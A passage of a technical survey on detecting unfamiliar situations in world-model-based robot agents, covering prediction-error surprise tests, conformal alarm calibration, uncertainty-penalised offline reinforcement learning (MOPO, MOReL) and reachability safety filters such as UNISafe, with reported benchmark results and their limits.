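| Four-legged robot: stronger damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |
| Pole balancing: stronger damping | 25.0; 0.77 | 94.5; 0.45 | 1.7; 0.52 |

All three methods detected the invisible cars almost at once. Changing the damping, which resists movement, alters each step only slightly, and no method detected this change better than chance on the four-legged robot, even when errors were added up. The ensemble method appeared very fast on pole balancing, but many of its early alarms were probably luck, because its false positive rate was 0.68 on that task and averaged 0.28 on the robot control tasks. The KL limit had a false positive rate of at most 0.01 in every unchanged environment.

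The detector was slower on a transformer-based world model. It detected three changes to Freeway after delays of 3 to 13 steps, and its AUROC fell to between 0.68 and 0.88. Zollicoffer and colleagues link this to situations the model had rarely seen in training, but the result matters for newer models because Dreamer 4 is also a transformer.

The agent's own habits also caused false alarms. An agent that always crossed a grid from left to right had never seen the back of a door, so the detector reacted to that view instead of the real change, which was a goal that no longer worked. Detection accuracy was 0.49 and rose to 0.91 after the agent trained from both sides.

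### Tests with impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about the physical world by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Researchers have adapted this violation-of-expectation test for video models, using prediction error in place of looking time. In a typical pair of videos, a ball rolls behind a screen in both but comes out again in only one. The model passes if its error is higher for the impossible video.

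Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model predicts the latent states of future frames from a few past ones, and the error at time t is the absolute difference between prediction and encoding:

Sₜ = ‖P(f(Vₜ:ₜ₊C)) − g(Vₜ:ₜ₊C₊M)‖₁

Here f encodes the C context frames, P predicts the next M frames, and g encodes the frames that actually followed. With no training on the test videos, V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes, against about 50% for untrained networks. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but did not clearly beat untrained networks on collisions or on objects passing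 through one another. Those two cases matter most for a robot arm, because it would damage the vase through contact.

These scores are also close to the method's best, since for most tests Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that worked best for each property. They report only a small loss from fixing that number. But in *Time-JEPA* (2026), the original V-JEPA scores 50.7%, almost exactly chance, on 2,048 GRASP pairs with 2 context frames and 14 predicted frames throughout. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the fixed setting. An agent would have to use fixed settings because it doesn't know in advance what kind of event will occur.

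*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a harder benchmark of 1,416 videos with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA 2 scored highest of the four predictive models, at 57.5% in the best of about a dozen settings, while people scored 96.4%.

A low score could mean that the latent state lacks the information or that the prediction error doesn't reflect it. Researchers can check with a probe, a small classifier trained on the latent states. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), probes on V-JEPA 2 scored from 41% to 78% on IntPhys 2 depending on their design, and in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) every model scored between about 55% and 68%. The latent states probably contain some of the information, but these results are too uneven to show how much.

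Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated physics from motion more directly. They rendered 256 versions of a scene in which a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Physically, the ball should stop if there is a platform and keep falling if there is a gap. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform, so the error was lower when the ball passed through a solid platform than when it landed normally.

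Where one measures the error also matters. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the part of each video that shows the impossible event. They compared the error in that part with the average over the whole scene, using a V-JEPA model trained on videos from cameras worn by young children. The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs of possible and impossible videos. In 24 pairs only the local error was higher for the impossible video, and in 19 pairs only the average was. The average can hide a large local error, and it can also be higher for the impossible video because of differences unrelated to the event.

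Models that take actions as input give clearer signals, at least for crude violations. In *No Gaussian Required* (2026), replacing either the action or the next state with one from another clip raised the error to between ten and a thousand times its normal size. Hristov and colleagues found that reversing the action raised the error in all three models they tested, but changing an object's colour raised it more, by about 16 times as much in one model.

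This sensitivity to colour varies between models. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports the ratio of the error when an object jumps to a new place to the error when something only changes colour. On a simple navigation task, the ratio was 1.3 for Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel and 7.5 for a model trained to compare the effects of different actions from the same state. The ratios were closer on two object-moving tasks, where LeWorldModel had 2.5 and 1.9 and the other model had 3.4 and 3.0. Training can evidently make the error respond more to impossible movement and less to appearance, but this test used only 100 events per task, all in simulation.

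### Comparing an error with its normal level

Most of these tests compare a model's error on two nearly identical videos. An agent sees only one version of events, so it has to decide whether its error is high without that comparison. Bordes and colleagues paired their videos because the ordinary level of error differs between settings, and they found that models did worse when judging videos one at a time.

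When Garrido and colleagues tested videos of objects vanishing or appearing on IntPhys, the average error was only slightly higher for impossible videos (0.57, standard deviation 0.012) than for possible ones (0.56, standard deviation 0.016). The highest error in each video separated the two groups much more clearly, at 0.61 against 0.577, because averaging can hide a short event. But the highest error also picks up harmless spikes, such as when an object enters the scene. To remove these, Garrido and colleagues took the lowest error over several context lengths for each starting frame.

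Hristov and colleagues tested a single surprise threshold on clips of falling balls. They set the threshold using 24 separate scenes, and it classified 53.9% of the test clips correctly, averaged over possible and impossible events. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

The solution is to compare each error with the errors that are normal for the same phase of the task. For a robot arm, moving through empty air is easy to predict and closing the gripper on a block is not. Suppose the error averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 while the arm reaches, and 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8 while it grasps. An error of 2.0 is then five standard deviations too high during the reach, but lower than usual during the grasp. A single threshold of 2.5 would miss the fault in the reach and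 go off in most normal grasps. If mⱼ and dⱼ are the mean and standard deviation for phase j, the corrected score is

uₜ = (eₜ − mⱼ) / dⱼ

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a system for robots that makes a similar correction without dividing the task into phases. It divides each error by the model's predicted standard deviation, averages the result over a window of time, and measures how far that average is from those in a set of normal reference runs. The method relies on accurate predicted standard deviations. If they have collapsed towards zero, as Singh found for the four-legged robot, ordinary errors become very large after the division. If the model predicts a wide spread because it has learned little about a situation, the anomaly score there would be lower.

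Setting a separate normal error level for each phase avoids that dependence, but someone has to define the phases and collect enough normal runs of each. A truly unfamiliar situation belongs to none of these phases, so the agent has to compare its error with the normal level for a phase that only resembles the situation.

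## Setting the alarm threshold

A score can work as an alarm only after someone decides how high it must be for the agent to react. In the earlier example, the forecasts for the vase had a variance of 1.00, which alone doesn't show whether the arm should stop. To judge that, engineers compare each score with the scores of runs that went well. The argument for caution assumes that they can do so before the agent meets anything unfamiliar.

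### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns held-out scores into a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate α. It works with any score, including ensemble disagreement and prediction error.

1. Record n normal runs that are not part of the training data.
2. Compute one score for each run.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
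5. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is above the threshold.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. Four of the runs score above it.

*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives a simple reason why this works. If a new run is also normal, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 calibration scores from lowest to highest. It is above the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5% probability. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the world model.

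The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the plain 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, and a new normal run has a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding it, which is 9.5% instead of 5%. The formula selects the 20th score, which lowers the chance to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a robot failure detector, uses the plain percentile and so treats its error rate as approximate. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula for α = 0.05 requires a rank higher than the number of scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. A 1% rate needs at least 99 runs, and a 0.1% rate needs 999.

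The 5% is also an average over the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have recorded, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 19 runs, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that more than 10% of future normal runs will exceed it.

### Why each run gets one score

The reasoning about ranks assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as likely in any other order. Scores from steps within a run aren't exchangeable. If the arm's prediction error is high at one moment of a grasp, it will probably be high a tenth of a second later, and shuffling the steps would destroy that pattern.

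With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, 99.4% of normal 100-step runs would contain at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. Real prediction errors cluster, so the true share would be lower, but calibrating on single steps doesn't show how much lower.

The usual solution is to take the highest score in each run, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so α now limits the share of normal runs with any false alarm. The sample is much smaller, however, because 99 runs of 500 steps provide 99 scores instead of 49,500. Seo and colleagues' safety filter is also calibrated on whole runs, as is KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask for help.

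The runs must still be exchangeable, so the calibration runs should come from the same policy and conditions as later use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that detectors calibrated on the policy's human training demonstrations, to save effort, flagged successful runs as failures because errors grow in the states that the policy's own actions lead to. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their policy's successful runs had median scores 2.2% to 8.4% lower than the demonstrations, so a threshold based on demonstrations might have been slightly too lenient.

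Someone also has to decide which runs count as normal. For the *Deployment-Time Reliability* experiments, researchers collected 50 successful runs for each simulated setting and manually removed any that succeeded in an unacceptable way, for example with jerky movement. If a robot closes a box but damages it, and that run stays in the calibration set, the detector may not raise an alarm when the robot damages another box.

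### False alarms and missed hazards

For a new run that is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the guarantee is

P(alarm) ≤ α

The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar or dangerous runs the alarm will catch. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that this depends on the score. An alarm that scored each run at random would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 5% of accidents. The 5% is also the share of normal runs that set off the alarm, not the share of alarms that are false, so most alarms could still be false if hazards are rare.

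To limit missed hazards instead, engineers can set the threshold using recorded accidents. Suppose they have recordings of 19 runs in which the arm knocked something over, each scored while a warning could still have helped. If the alarm goes off at the lowest of these 19 scores or higher, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of missing a new accident of the same kind.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrated a driver warning system and a robotic grasping system in this way. It showed that about 1/ε dangerous examples are enough to keep the miss rate below ε. A simulator was used to judge which situations would become dangerous without a correction. The false-alarm rate was low in its tests, but the method doesn't guarantee a low rate. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning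 system for a simulated quadcopter used 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1 in 26. Adding recordings of safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening that guarantee.

This kind of calibration would suit the vase example, but breaking 19 vases is expensive unless it can be done in simulation. It also covers only hazards like those already recorded. An alarm for unfamiliar situations is supposed to help with new kinds of hazards, but neither kind of calibration can guarantee how many of those it will catch.

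### Detectors for real robots

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calibration to detect failures of a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. Its small world model has about 570,000 trainable parameters and is built on the latent states of a large pretrained video encoder. From a short history of images from the grippers, joint positions and actions, the model predicts a mean and standard deviation for each number in the next latent state. The researchers trained it only on normal runs, in which a technician operated the robot remotely.

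Their main score was the average predicted standard deviation, and they also tested the prediction error. They smoothed each score over 50 steps and took its highest value in the run. They used 83 normal runs for training and validation, 7 for calibration, and 7 for testing, along with 9 failures, most of them dropped cables. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 15% and averaged the results over 32 ways of splitting the 14 held-out normal runs into calibration and test sets.

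The main score comes from a single model's predicted spread, which cannot distinguish randomness from the model's lack of knowledge, and training does not force the spread to widen in unfamiliar situations. The score rose just before the robot dropped a cable. It also rose during abandoned attempts to grasp one, which were harmless but rare in the training data.

FAIL-Detect, from the earlier paper *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), monitors the robot's observations and planned actions without a world model. It too trains only on successful runs. Its best score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to convert familiar observations into bell-curve noise. The score is the squared distance between the converted observation and the centre of that noise, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

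FAIL-Detect's threshold varies over the run:

ηₜ = μₜ + h wₜ

Xu and colleagues split the calibration runs into two groups. The first group supplies the average score μₜ at each step, and can also supply a width wₜ based on how much the scores vary there. For each run in the second group, they find the largest value of (score − μₜ) / wₜ. They set h to the 95th percentile of these values, which makes the threshold at each step μₜ + h·wₜ. The threshold can then be high while the arm grasps and low while it reaches, without anyone defining the phases. But this works only if the runs keep roughly the same pace, since a slow but normal grasp would be compared with the threshold for a later step.

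The tests covered four simulated tasks and two on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures use whichever score did best in each setting, which nobody could have known beforehand. Across 16 simulated comparisons, logpZO was among the top three scores in 11. An earlier detector called STAC, which measures whether a policy's successive plans agree, made the top three in 9, and distance from clusters of training observations did so in 3. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step, against 0.04 or less for logpZO, and usually detected failures only after a successful run would have ended.

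Huang and colleagues then compared logpZO with scores from a world model on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real surgical robot. Their model predicts the latent state four steps ahead from the last four states and the intervening actions. To score an observed state, they run the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, then measure how unlikely that noise is. This score is closer to log-probability surprise than to ordinary prediction error because it allows for more than one normal outcome.

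They calibrated with 19 successful runs and α = 0.05, so each threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. The test set had 80 successes and 320 failures of 20 kinds. The table compares the wrist-camera results with those from the two-armed robot. Both teams adapted logpZO to their own data.

| Score | Two-armed robot: normal runs flagged | Two-armed robot: failures caught | Surgical robot: normal runs flagged | Surgical robot: failures caught |
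|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 12.1% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| World model's prediction error | 11.7% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 19.7% |
| World model run backwards | – | – | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| logpZO | 13.2% | 91.3% | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| Image reconstruction error | 19.4% | 45.8% | – | – |
| Random numbers | 44.7% | 25.7% | – | – |

On the surgical tasks, the same calibration gave detection rates from 4.1% to 95.6%, depending on the score. The uncertainty score did best on one robot and worst on the other, although it was calculated differently in each case. Ward and colleagues used standard deviations that their model predicts directly, while Huang and colleagues measured the spread of 16 forecasts from a model that wasn't designed to output uncertainty estimates.

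The results for the two-armed robot are very rough. Each of the nine failures counts for 11 percentage points, so the gap between 95.1% and 91.3% is smaller than the effect of one run. The random numbers flagged 44.7% of normal runs, although calibration should have limited false alarms to about 15% for any score. Ward and colleagues also noticed that false-alarm rates didn't always match the target, and suspect that the set of normal runs was too small.

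The surgical results are more solid, but they depend heavily on the camera. From a fixed camera, the backwards score caught 46.2% of failures, about the same as logpZO. When the needle started in an unfamiliar place, the backwards score caught 3 of 20 failures from that camera, while logpZO caught 19. This is probably because the world model starts its forecast from the abnormal scene, so everything that follows can look consistent. With the wrist camera, the detector caught 98.7% of failures the researchers caused deliberately, but 87.8% of those that arose naturally. The average delay after a failure began was 0.98 seconds, which is too long to prevent fast failures such as a vase falling.

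### When conditions change

Xu and colleagues also tested how thresholds set on familiar runs performed in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the thresholds worked well even after a camera moved by 10 centimetres. On the real robot, the researchers either crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. In these conditions, the thresholds flagged most runs as failures, and with some scores they flagged nearly every successful run. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that some of them should perhaps count as failures.

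Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but the threshold is then no longer set in advance, and the robot has to work there without a suitable alarm while someone collects the runs. The recalibration sets were also too small, with only 13 or 14 runs to set the width of the band, when a 5% guarantee needs at least 19.

*SAFECAST* (2026) describes preparing for such changes by deliberately altering images, instructions and scenes, then using the resulting runs for training and calibration. Detection improved in simulation and on a real robot arm, but the formal guarantee does not cover arbitrary new conditions, and the detector may do worse when a change is unlike those used in training and calibration. Engineers can therefore set a threshold in advance for conditions like those they calibrated in, but for other conditions they have only evidence from particular tests,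 with no guarantee about false alarms or missed hazards.

Another approach is to adjust the threshold during use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the score at step t exceeded the threshold and 0 if not. The threshold is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of earlier scores, and γ sets the speed of the adjustment. Each score above the threshold lowers αₜ and so raises the threshold, while each score below it lowers the threshold slightly. After T steps,

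|(1/T) Σ errₜ − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of scores, even if they are not exchangeable. When αₜ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and no score can exceed it, and when αₜ rises above one, every score exceeds the threshold. This keeps αₜ from drifting far, so the average error rate must approach the target over time.

In tests on forecasts of share-price volatility with γ = 0.005, the method's forecast ranges contained the true value close to 90% of the time, as intended, even during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed badly. However, that rate is an average over windows of 500 trading days.

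The long-run alarm rate can stay at 5% even if the alarm is mostly silent during a dangerous minute. Suppose the block starts to slip, and for one minute every prediction error is higher than all the calibration scores, which stay fixed. The robot takes ten steps per second, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005. Starting from αₜ = 0.05, the alarm goes off for 11 steps in a row, which pushes αₜ below zero and makes the threshold infinite. For the rest of the minute it goes off only about once every two seconds, although the danger is the same throughout. An agent that stops at the first alarm is unaffected, but one that waits for several alarms in a row could carry on.

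A correct long-run frequency doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time (*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, 2026). For example, an alarm that sounds for the first three minutes of every hour has a long-run rate of exactly 5%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but these depend on how quickly conditions change.

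*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the same update to make a robot more cautious instead of silencing an alarm. The score is the world model's prediction error, and the threshold is a radius around the next predicted latent state. A safety filter assumes the worst state within that radius, so larger errors lead to earlier intervention. The method also limits the radius, using whole calibration runs, so the filter doesn't consider physically meaningless states.

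Their guarantee combines this limit with the adaptive update, and it is loose over short periods. With the settings for their real robot arm, which runs at 15 steps per second, it allows errors outside the radius in up to 56% of the steps of a 10-second run, and this bound is guaranteed for only 75% of runs. The limit on the radius also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break this assumption, because when it intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements that may not appear in any calibration run.

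## Planning that penalizes uncertain predictions

Besides setting off an alarm, an uncertainty score can help a planner choose among candidate actions by favoring those whose results the model can predict well. This is meant to address a weakness in planning with any learned model.

### Why planners find their models' mistakes

Suppose the robot arm's planner compares 800 movements, as V-JEPA 2's planner did, and all are equally good. Each forecast score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner will pick the movement with the highest score, which on average will be about 3.2 points too high. If one more movement were actually 2 points better and its forecast were exactly right, the planner would almost always pick one of the overrated movements instead.

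Overestimating an action's score does more harm than underestimating it, because the planner passes over actions whose scores are too low. Searching longer doesn't help, because each new round draws samples around the previous round's highest-scoring actions, which moves the search towards the overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. One example is a forecast in which the gripper passes through the middle of the table while the vase stays standing.

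The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from fixed recordings and cannot try out its actions. An agent that can practise will act on a false forecast, observe the real result and retrain its model, but an offline agent cannot correct the mistake this way. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) cites an earlier result that learning a model from recordings and simply planning in it can produce a policy arbitrarily far from the best one. The damage is not always that large. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) reports that an ordinary model-based method with no protection against exploitation did much better on two offline tasks than a method without a model.

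### Two remedies from 2020

Both papers proposed making the model pessimistic where it is uncertain. Their methods are now classic, and most later work modifies one or the other.

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, u is the estimated uncertainty of the model's prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent learns inside the model as usual, but with r̃ in place of r.

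Yu and colleagues proved that, under one strong assumption, a policy's return in the penalized model is never higher than its true return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1.

1. The gap between a policy's return in the model and its true return is a sum over the steps of the rollout. Each step contributes γ times the difference between the value of the state the model predicts and the value of the state that would really follow.
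2. That difference is at most c × d. Here d is the distance between the predicted and the real distribution of next states, and c limits how large a state's value can be. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, then c = r_max / (1 − γ).
3. If u is at least as large as d for every state and action, a penalty with λ = γc removes at least as much reward as the model's errors could have added.

A policy that scores 50 in the penalized model would score at least 50 in the real environment, so the planner can no longer benefit from the model's mistakes.

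The guarantee assumes that u never underestimates the error, even for states and actions that appear in no recording. It also requires a very large λ. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, λ is 99, so a forecast that is off by only 0.01 is penalized by nearly a full step's reward. For these reasons, the practical algorithm uses a rough estimate of u, and users have to tune λ. Tuning it by testing policies in the real world requires the trial and error that offline learning is meant to avoid.

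MOReL instead uses a hard boundary, labeling each state-action pair as known or unknown. Any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. In theory, a pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In practice, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a pair counts as unknown if the ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

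Kidambi and colleagues proved a similar bound: the true return is at least the pessimistic return minus some error terms. One of these terms is 2γ r_max α / (1 − γ)², where α bounds the model's error in the regions labelled as known. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and α = 0.01, this term is 198, while the range of possible returns is only 200. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the model is extremely accurate in those regions.

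The MOReL paper also showed that the loss from this caution, compared with the best policy, depends on the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the best policy would enter unknown territory. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.90 if T is 10 and 0.007 if T is 500. If the only good route starts with an unfamiliar move, MOReL will probably not find it.

On standard simulated benchmarks, MOReL matched or beat the best known results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, against 5 for the best earlier method. Some newer methods end the rollout at an unknown state-action pair. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of zero, which deters the agent only if continuing would earn more than zero.

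### One choice at several penalties

Suppose the arm can carry the block along a familiar path around the vase, carry it along a shorter path close to the vase, or stay still. The model predicts a return of 7 for the familiar path, with a total uncertainty of 0.5, and a return of 10 for the short path, with a total uncertainty of 2.5. Staying still returns 0 with no uncertainty.

| λ | Around the vase | Short path | Staying still | Choice |
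|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 0 | Short path |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Short path |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 | Around the vase |
| 5 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 0 | Around the vase |
| 20 | −3.0 | −40.0 | 0 | Staying still |

The planner's choice changes at λ = 1.5 and again at λ = 14. If the vase would fall on the short path, that path is worth only 2, and any λ between those values gives the right choice. The penalized score is a true lower bound only from λ = 3.2, so a planner can choose well without that guarantee. If the vase would stay up, the planner loses 3 points when λ is between 1.5 and 14, and all 10 when λ is above 14.

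A large enough predicted reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty. If the model wrongly predicted 20 for the short path, the arm would take it at λ = 2, because its penalized reward of 15 would exceed the familiar path's 6. With an uncertainty threshold of 1, MOReL would reject the short path whatever reward the model predicted, and it would still give the familiar path its full 7 points. Yu and colleagues see MOPO's softer rule as an advantage because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar territory. That is useful in a benchmark where a mistake loses a few points, but less so if one risky action breaks the vase.

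### Objections to the penalties

Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate tracking the real error, which it does imperfectly. MOPO's practical version doesn't use ensemble disagreement. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO tried only the largest spread predicted by any ensemble member, which estimates randomness, not lack of knowledge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that MOPO-style methods typically measure epistemic uncertainty through disagreement, which is true of many successors but not of the original. The comparison of such measures mentioned earlier found that ensemble variance tracked the true error better but could still be low far from the data.

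*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the data contain expert behaviour. With a good estimate of u this should not happen, because the expert's recorded actions should carry only a small penalty.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raised a more basic objection, that model errors are not the main problem. When the paper replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated environments, there were no model errors left to penalize, yet the methods failed completely in most environments.

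The cause is how these methods train their value function, which estimates the future return from each state. They train it on short rollouts that start from recorded states, and the estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next. Some states appear only as the last state of a rollout, so the agent never trains on any action taken from them. If their estimated values happen to be too high, training doesn't correct them, and the error spreads back to earlier states.

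This casts doubt on the usual explanation of why the penalties helped in benchmarks. With a learned model, states at the edge of a rollout are often uncertain too, so the penalties may have worked partly by lowering the learned values of those states. This doesn't show that model exploitation is harmless, though. A planner like V-JEPA 2's compares the predicted end state with a goal photograph and has no learned value function, but it can still choose a path because of a false forecast.

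Another reply is that better uncertainty estimates and more careful training can make the penalty work. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalizes epistemic uncertainty and uses a learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the model's errors, but the method still relies on the ensemble's predictions disagreeing where the model is wrong.

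MOPO also poses a safety problem because it adds up penalties over the whole path. Ten slightly uncertain steps with u = 0.3 are penalized more than one very uncertain step with u = 2.5 and nine certain ones. The planner would choose the second path, although its one uncertain step could be the one that hits the vase. To avoid harm, a planner must consider the worst step of a path as well as the total.

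### Safety filters and reachability

A safety filter replaces the actions it refuses with those of a backup policy, so the original policy can pursue its task without considering safety. The filter should interfere only when necessary, and the difficult part is interfering early enough.

Suppose the arm is moving towards the vase and can change its speed by at most 1 centimetre per step at each step. If it is moving at 3 centimetres per step and brakes as hard as it can, it moves 2 centimetres, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 centimetres to stop. If it is only 2 centimetres from the vase, a collision is already unavoidable, even though the arm hasn't touched the vase yet. A filter that reacted only to contact, or to a short distance, could react too late.

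Reachability analysis finds all the states from which failure is unavoidable. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative when state s is a failure. The safety value V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best from now on:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state after a) }

If V is negative, even the best actions lead to failure. In the example, the margin is the distance to the vase. When the arm is 5 centimetres away and moving at 3 centimetres per step, V is 5 − 3 = 2, so it can still stop in time. If the policy proposes keeping the same speed, the arm would end up 2 centimetres away at speed 3, where V is −1, so the filter blocks that action. Slowing to 2 centimetres per step would leave the arm 3 centimetres away, where V is still 2, so the filter carries out that action instead.

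Nobody can write down the states and dynamics this way for a robot with cameras, so researchers compute V inside a world model. They record runs, label the moments of failure, and train a classifier that gives the margin ℓ for each latent state. They then use reinforcement learning on rollouts to find an approximate V and a backup policy.

Such a filter is reliable only if the rollouts are accurate. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car had to avoid a region that its training recordings never entered. When rolled forward into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter relying on this forecast would classify driving into the region as safe.

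### UNISafe

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's remedy for this, UNISafe, adds the model's uncertainty to the state. Each latent state z becomes a pair (z, u), where u is the ensemble disagreement about the transition that led there. They then change the safety margin to

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the calibrated uncertainty threshold and κ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a known failure or if u exceeds ε, so a transition that the model cannot predict counts as a failure, like a collision. The reachability calculation then also covers earlier states from which the robot could no longer avoid such a transition. MOReL's HALT state is similar in spirit, but UNISafe keeps the lowest margin on the path where MOReL adds up rewards.

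To set the threshold ε in the simulated tasks, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy scored each held-out calibration run by the 95th percentile of its uncertainty instead of the highest value, because noise in the highest values had raised the threshold so far that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions. This weakens the guarantee, since up to 5% of the steps in a normal run may now be above the threshold.

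The first tests used a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. In one test, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden area, so unfamiliarity was the filter's only sign of danger. They knew the true dynamics, so they could check whether the filter classified every state correctly. They then raised and lowered the disagreement threshold by 0.3, where the highest possible disagreement with ten ensemble members is 2.3.

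| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |

Setting the threshold too low makes the filter somewhat overcautious, but setting it too high makes it miss more than half of the dangerous states.

Measures of the predicted state alone did badly. A density estimator that scored only the familiarity of the predicted state detected 56% of unsafe states, while one that scored the state and action together detected 87%. The model tends to predict a familiar-looking state from an unfamiliar situation, as with the jumping car, so the filter has to evaluate the transition and not just its result. MOPO's measure, the largest predicted spread, detected 88% of unsafe states but accepted only 78% of safe ones.

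In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data consisted of 1,000 expert runs that kept clear of danger and 50 random runs. A filter that accounted only for the labelled failures classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Both filters kept the car safe in 97–98% of runs from about 10,000 safe starting points. But on 181 difficult starts with the car facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe in 82% of runs and the simpler filter in 63%. This difference disappeared with 500 random runs in the training data, because both filters then classified states equally well.

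In this task, areas outside the map were safe but absent from the data, so penalizing them would have made the car too cautious. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, but a robot with only a camera wouldn't have that information.

Next, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A DreamerV3 policy proposed the actions, and the researchers trained the world model on 3,000 of the policy's runs, both safe and unsafe. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. An incompletion is a run that ends without success or a safety failure, typically because the arm has stalled.

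| Filter | Success | Failure | Incompletion | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
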